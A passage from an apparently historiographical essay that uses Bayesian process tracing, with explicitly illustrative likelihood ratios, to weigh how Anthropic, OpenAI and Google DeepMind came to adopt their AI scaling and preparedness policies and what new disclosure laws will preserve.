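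The public record is much fuller for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind, which can badly mislead anyone comparing how their policies originated. OpenAI's record includes a public board crisis, long press investigations and a trial. Google DeepMind's consists of little more than a research paper, the framework, an announcement and a list of fifteen names. A reader of both will conclude that quarrels and rivalry shaped OpenAI's policy while Google DeepMind's grew calmly out of research. That may be true, but the records would give this impression either way, because only OpenAI's leaders fell out in public.

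The difference between the records on OpenAI and Google DeepMind is also smaller than it looks. Nearly everything known about what happened inside OpenAI concerns who should run the company and whether it betrayed its nonprofit mission. The public record of who proposed its Preparedness Framework, and why, is about as thin as Google DeepMind's. The fairest comparison uses only the kinds of document that both companies published, and leaves out the gossip about OpenAI until someone finds similar material about Google DeepMind.

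### What new disclosure rules will preserve

Historians should find later policies easier to reconstruct. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish on their websites, according to CalMatters's summary of the bill. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to publish its reasons for dropping its promise to define safety levels in advance, a change it listed under "minor updates". New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

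Legal duties also affect what a framework shows about a company's motives. No law required Anthropic to publish its RSP in 2023, so it had some other reason to do so. A company that publishes a framework in 2026 may believe in it or may only be obeying the law, and readers can't tell which from the text.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 will be of limited help, because legislators designed them for employees who report dangers or breaches of the law. An employee who remembers that executives wanted a policy out before a summit has neither to report, and would still have to consider confidentiality. In the law's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators say they hope the public will learn more about what advanced models can do, but they don't mention how companies came to make their rules.

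Companies have also begun to publish risk reports, which set out the dangers of their current models and the safeguards against them. These should give later historians a dated record of what each company claimed to know, though each company decides what to include. Outside investigators with access to internal records can check some of those claims. How much the public learns depends on the terms of the investigation. OpenAI, for example, published only a short summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. An investigator hired to explain a 2026 incident will have no reason to open files from 2023 unless the old policy is part of the explanation.

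Filings for a stock-market listing may turn out to be the most useful of the new sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by late May 2026 OpenAI was moving towards a public offering and Elon Musk was planning a very large one for SpaceX, which had merged with his AI company xAI. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to describe its business and main risks, and investors can sue over a false statement that matters, so a sentence in a prospectus about why OpenAI adopted its framework would deserve more trust than the same sentence in a blog post. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also eventually publishes its staff's questions about a filing and the company's answers, and the staff might ask for the facts behind a vague claim about safety. But a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares, who have little use for the history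 of a policy from 2023. Alphabet, for example, has filed such documents for two decades, and researchers would not look there for Google DeepMind's reasons.

These rules all apply to what companies do now, so none requires Anthropic to publish a draft from the summer of 2023 or Christiano to look for a message from the autumn of 2022. Meanwhile, records may be lost as people change jobs and phones and companies close old accounts. A researcher who can't get the records released could ask the people who have them to preserve them, perhaps by depositing copies with a university library that agrees to keep them sealed for ten or twenty years, as politicians often do with their papers. This would take the companies little effort, and the participants could date the documents while they still remember them.

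## Combining the sources into a causal judgement

Unless more records come out, researchers have to judge what caused the scaling policies from a few documents with known dates and some recollections from people with a stake in the story, with large gaps between them. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means explaining a single case by comparing rival explanations against detailed evidence about it. Many of them now base the method on Bayes' rule, a theorem about how much a new fact should change a belief. Bennett (2022) wrote in *A Seminal Achievement* that a clear account of this logic helps even people who prefer not to use numbers.

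The rule is simplest when written with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean that it is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 75 per cent. To take account of new evidence, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If a document has a 20 per cent chance of turning up under one hypothesis and a 5 per cent chance under its rival, the likelihood ratio is 4, and finding the document shifts even odds to 4 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. Bennett earlier used these figures to illustrate a smoking-gun test. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, objected that a ratio of 4 is too weak to count as a smoking gun, and suggested reserving "decisive" for a ratio of about 1,000. They would drop Van Evera's named tests because evidence varies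 in strength by degree.

A likelihood ratio requires two specific hypotheses. Fairfield and Charman imagine a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted the glove, it proves little. If the other suspect is a stranger, the glove is strong evidence against A. We can't estimate how likely the glove would be if A were innocent until we specify who else might have done it.

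They also treat testimony as the fact that somebody said something. So the evidence from Anthropic's video is that Amodei *said* in 2024 that he and Christiano had discussed limits on scaling in late 2022. A researcher has to ask how likely he was to say this under each hypothesis, given what he knew and what he stood to gain.

### Three witnesses or one

As an example, we can estimate how likely it is that Anthropic would have published a scaling policy by late 2023 without the 2023 surge. We start from even odds, and all the numbers in this example are illustrative.

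Suppose three people say that Anthropic's leaders wanted a policy for their own reasons, and that each is three times as likely to say so if the company would have published one anyway as if it would not. If the odds that it would have published anyway start even, they rise to 3 to 1 after the first statement, 9 to 1 after the second and 27 to 1 after the third, a probability of 96 per cent. But if the second and third people only heard the story from the first, they would repeat it whether or not it was true. Their statements then add no evidence, and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

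Most real witnesses fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. Suppose a witness with direct knowledge has a 60 per cent chance of telling this story if Anthropic would have published anyway and a 20 per cent chance if it wouldn't have, while someone repeating the first witness always tells it. If there is an even chance that the second witness is repeating the first, the probability of the second statement is 80 per cent under the first hypothesis and 60 per cent under the second, so its likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33. If the same is true of the third witness, the final odds are 5.3 to 1. Even a one-in-five chance of repetition for each of the two later witnesses cuts the odds from 27 to 1 to less than 11 to 1.

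The obvious witnesses for Anthropic are Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky. Only Amodei has described the late-2022 conversation, so they count as one source on it. They are more independent on the design of the scheme, since Christiano and Karnofsky each worked on it and knew first-hand what they had done. But they worked with the same small group of people and had been discussing the subject with them for years.

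In their study of a Chilean tax reform, Fairfield and Charman found that a former president and a finance ministry official gave the same explanation of why it had passed. They counted the two statements as one piece of evidence because the men had presumably talked about it at length. The three accounts of Anthropic's policy should also count as one piece of evidence.

Even a single ratio of 3 is too high for this question. If Anthropic would never have published without the surge, Amodei and Christiano could still have had their conversation, Christiano could still have designed the scheme, and all three would probably still describe it much as they do now. A ratio of 1.5 seems more reasonable.

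### Would Anthropic have published without the surge?

The question needs to be more precise before the rest of the evidence is considered. "Without the surge" has to mean that ChatGPT still came out and the models still improved, but the public and governments paid no more attention than they had in 2022. Removing the models' progress too would change the question. "By late 2023" can mean by 31 December 2023. A "no" could then mean, for example, that the company adopted a policy in 2024, had a private rule that it never published, or had no policy at all.

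The time Amodei said he and a co-founder spent on the policy adds up to roughly eight or nine weeks of one person's work, which would have fitted into the year. It is uncertain whether they would have made the time if nobody outside had been asking.

| Evidence | Illustrative ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony of Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky, counted once | 1.5 | They would tell a similar story either way |
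| Anthropic's promise of thresholds in March 2023 | 2 | It came before the calls for a pause, though 14 weeks after ChatGPT |
| Only Anthropic had a policy by September 2023 | 1.25 | All the large companies felt the surge, so something about Anthropic mattered |
| OpenAI staff proposed capability tests in April 2022, but OpenAI announced no policy until October 2023 | 1/2 | At a similar company, insiders with the idea were not enough |
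| Serious drafting probably began around June 2023 | 2/3 | The plan seems to have waited until public attention was high |

Multiplying the five ratios gives 1.25, so the odds move from even to 1.25 to 1, a probability of 56 per cent. The table omits the fact that no Anthropic draft from before ChatGPT is known, because the ratio for that fact is very close to 1, as it is for most cases where no private record is known.

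Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. If the three witnesses were independent and each had a ratio of 3, the result would rise to 22.5 to 1, or 96 per cent. Leaving out the comparison with OpenAI gives 71 per cent, and leaving out the March promise gives 38 per cent. A reader who started at 3 to 1 against would end at 29 per cent, and one who started at 3 to 1 in favour would end at 79 per cent. Whether the witnesses are independent therefore affects the result most, followed by the reader's opinion before seeing any evidence.

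Anyone who finds the evidence for the insider account overwhelming has probably treated accounts from one circle of colleagues as independent. After correcting for this, the question is nearly open, though the evidence perhaps leans slightly towards the view that Anthropic would have published anyway. It isn't strong enough to defend an estimate of 56 per cent over one of 45.

### Whether the numbers help

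There is a case for not using figures at all, because each ratio above is a guess and multiplying guesses can make them look like measurements. Fairfield and Charman, who invented much of this method, point out that in physics a theory and a description of the instrument fix how probable each reading is, whereas nobody has a procedure for turning an interview into a probability. Giving a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve this, because the ends of the range are guesses too. Fairfield and Charman also warn that when evidence points both ways, small changes in the numbers can reverse the answer, as they do here. The method is also laborious. Their full analysis of one Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which had covered three other cases as well.

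A historian who writes "several participants confirm that the policy grew out of early safety concerns" is also guessing how strong the evidence is, but without showing the guesses. By writing "several", the historian treats the participants as independent, and by writing "confirm", gives each of them a high likelihood ratio. Readers can challenge these guesses more easily when they are set out in a table. Bennett quotes the political scientist Macartan Humphreys as saying that Bayesian analysis makes transparent "the judgments we had to be making anyway".

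Fairfield and Charman think explicit numbers are most useful when people disagree. Suppose one researcher puts the chance that Anthropic would have published anyway at 90 per cent and another puts it at 40. In prose they might argue at length about the founders' sincerity, but writing down their ratios might show that they agree on that and differ over whether OpenAI's slowness is evidence about Anthropic. They could then look at how the two companies differed in 2022. Researchers can also publish only their ratios and let readers choose their own starting odds.

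This seems a good enough reason to do the calculation, and also a reason not to quote its result without the assumptions.

### Why one source can be strong and weak

In the Chilean case, the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. Fairfield argued that it did so because the president had publicly challenged it to, after its own candidate complained about inequality. Officials told her that the government had considered ending the subsidy several times before and given up each time because the right resisted. She and Charman judged this evidence about 1,000 times as probable under her explanation as under one that credited Chile's consensual party system, since that system was already in place when the government gave up before. But they judged it only about twice as probable under her explanation as under a third, that the right's supporters by then owned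 fewer of the assets the subsidy favoured.

The strength of Anthropic's September 2023 statement that ARC Evals originated the framework also depends on the question. It is good evidence on who had the idea, because a company keen to please governments would probably have credited British officials if the design had come from them. An illustrative ratio of 5 seems fair, even allowing for Anthropic's belief that rivals would prefer a scheme from a third party. On why the policy appeared in September, the ratio is about 1, because Anthropic would have given the same credit in June or December. The exact date of Donelan's letter to the companies could help explain the timing but would show almost nothing about who had the idea.

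The table gives the best available source for each of the five questions at each company. The last question doesn't apply to Anthropic, whose policy came first.

| Question | Company | Best source | Main weakness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea? | Anthropic | Anthropic's and METR's acknowledgements from 2023 | The two groups worked together | Fairly high |
| | OpenAI | Kokotajlo's and Chan's forum comments | They remember tests, not a policy | Moderate for the tests, low for the policy |
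| | Google DeepMind | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Its authors came from several organisations | Moderate |
| Who wrote the text? | Anthropic | Amodei's remarks at Bletchley | He had reason to stress his own part | Fairly high |
| | OpenAI | The announcement of Madry's Preparedness team | Leading a team isn't the same as drafting | Low to moderate |
| | Google DeepMind | The fifteen names in the framework | No record of who did what | High |
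| Who got it adopted? | Anthropic | The announcement of the board's approval | Leaves out who argued for it | High for the approval, low for the rest |
| | OpenAI | The framework's rules on who decides | Nobody has described the decision to adopt it | Low |
| | Google DeepMind | The post introducing the framework | Doesn't identify who approved it | Low |
| Why did it appear then? | Anthropic | The March 2023 essay, with Amodei's account of the drafting | Explains the plan better than the date | Low to moderate |
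| | OpenAI | Its October 2023 update for the UK government | Came after both the RSP and the British request | Low |
| | Google DeepMind | The publication date, four days before the Seoul summit | A date alone doesn't show a motive | Low to moderate |
| Why did it follow? | OpenAI | Its acknowledgement of others' policies | Shows that it had read them, not why it acted | Low |
| | Google DeepMind | The introductory post's reference to an "emerging approach" | The British government used the same language | Low |

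Confidence is highest on questions that companies like to answer, such as who deserves credit, and lowest on motive and timing. OpenAI's entries are no stronger than Google DeepMind's, despite the trial and the long press investigations.

### Did the other companies follow Anthropic?

Even if Anthropic needed no outside pressure to adopt its policy, its example might have had no effect on other labs or a decisive one. Whether it influenced them is a separate causal claim that needs its own evidence.

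The claim that Anthropic led other companies comes mostly from Anthropic. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic's actions "often cause the other companies to follow us", though he added that it sometimes follows them. In its 2026 post on the rewrite, Anthropic claimed only to have encouraged the other companies. These statements come from the same company, so they count as one source, and that company has a strong motive to believe it led. In the founders' video, one of them recalls wanting to build safety institutions at Anthropic first, "but make it exportable". This is evidence that they hoped others would copy them, but not that anyone did.

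OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has at least three possible explanations: Anthropic's example, the British request, and OpenAI's own evaluation work, which went back to 2022. All three may have contributed. Bayes' rule, as Fairfield and Charman apply it, requires mutually exclusive hypotheses, so each hypothesis here has to claim that its explanation was the *main* reason OpenAI had a policy by December 2023. Critics have objected that real causes overlap. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to these critics, defends the requirement because it makes people say exactly how their explanation differs from the alternatives.

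The figures below are again illustrative. Each is the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation was the main one.

| Evidence | Anthropic's example | British request | OpenAI's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' policies | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It announced its plan alongside its reply to the British government | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| It published less than two months after the announcement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
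| Result from equal starting chances | 28% | 42% | 30% |

The request ranks first only because of the second row. If the summit was just a convenient occasion for an announcement that OpenAI would have made anyway, the three figures in that row should be equal. The results then become 37, 24 and 39 per cent, which puts the request last. We can't tell from the published record which of these two readings of the announcement is right.

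The British request and Anthropic's example reached more companies than the three that had detailed scaling policies by the Seoul summit, so neither explains why it was those three. But staff from all three had signed the May 2023 paper on dangerous capability evaluations. The companies that responded seem to have been those that already employed people who believed in such tests. Three companies are too few to prove this, and they also had some of the strongest models, which might be why they employed such people.

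The claim that Anthropic led is even weaker for Google DeepMind, because its researchers had made most of the argument before the RSP came out. Anthropic's example can't have given them the idea, though it may have helped them persuade their executives.

It is also possible that no lab led the others. Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast in autumn 2023 that he had been talking to other labs besides Anthropic. If he gave several companies the same advice and Anthropic acted on it fastest, the others would appear to be following Anthropic when they were following him. "Encouraged" is therefore a fair word for Anthropic's influence on OpenAI, which had certainly read other organisations' policies, but the evidence does not support "caused".

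### Errors to check for

A story repeated in respectable publications is easy to count twice, as with the complaints about Altman that go back to Murati. A simple precaution is to note how the source of each statement came to know it before giving the statement a ratio.

Dates are often the firmest evidence available, but they are better at ruling out causes than at identifying them. OpenAI published its framework after Anthropic's RSP, Donelan's request, the Bletchley summit and Altman's dismissal. Any of the four could have been a cause, and the order alone doesn't show which ones were. Dates do rule out Donelan's request as the origin of Anthropic's March promise, because the promise came first.

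Researchers may also generalise from the best-documented company to all three. They might do this with OpenAI because its quarrels were public, or with Anthropic because its founders have talked about the RSP. Someone who relies on the founders' accounts will tend to conclude that scaling policies come from founders. The figure of 56 per cent applies only to Anthropic. A researcher asking the same question about Google DeepMind would have to start again from even odds and would have much less evidence for adjusting them.
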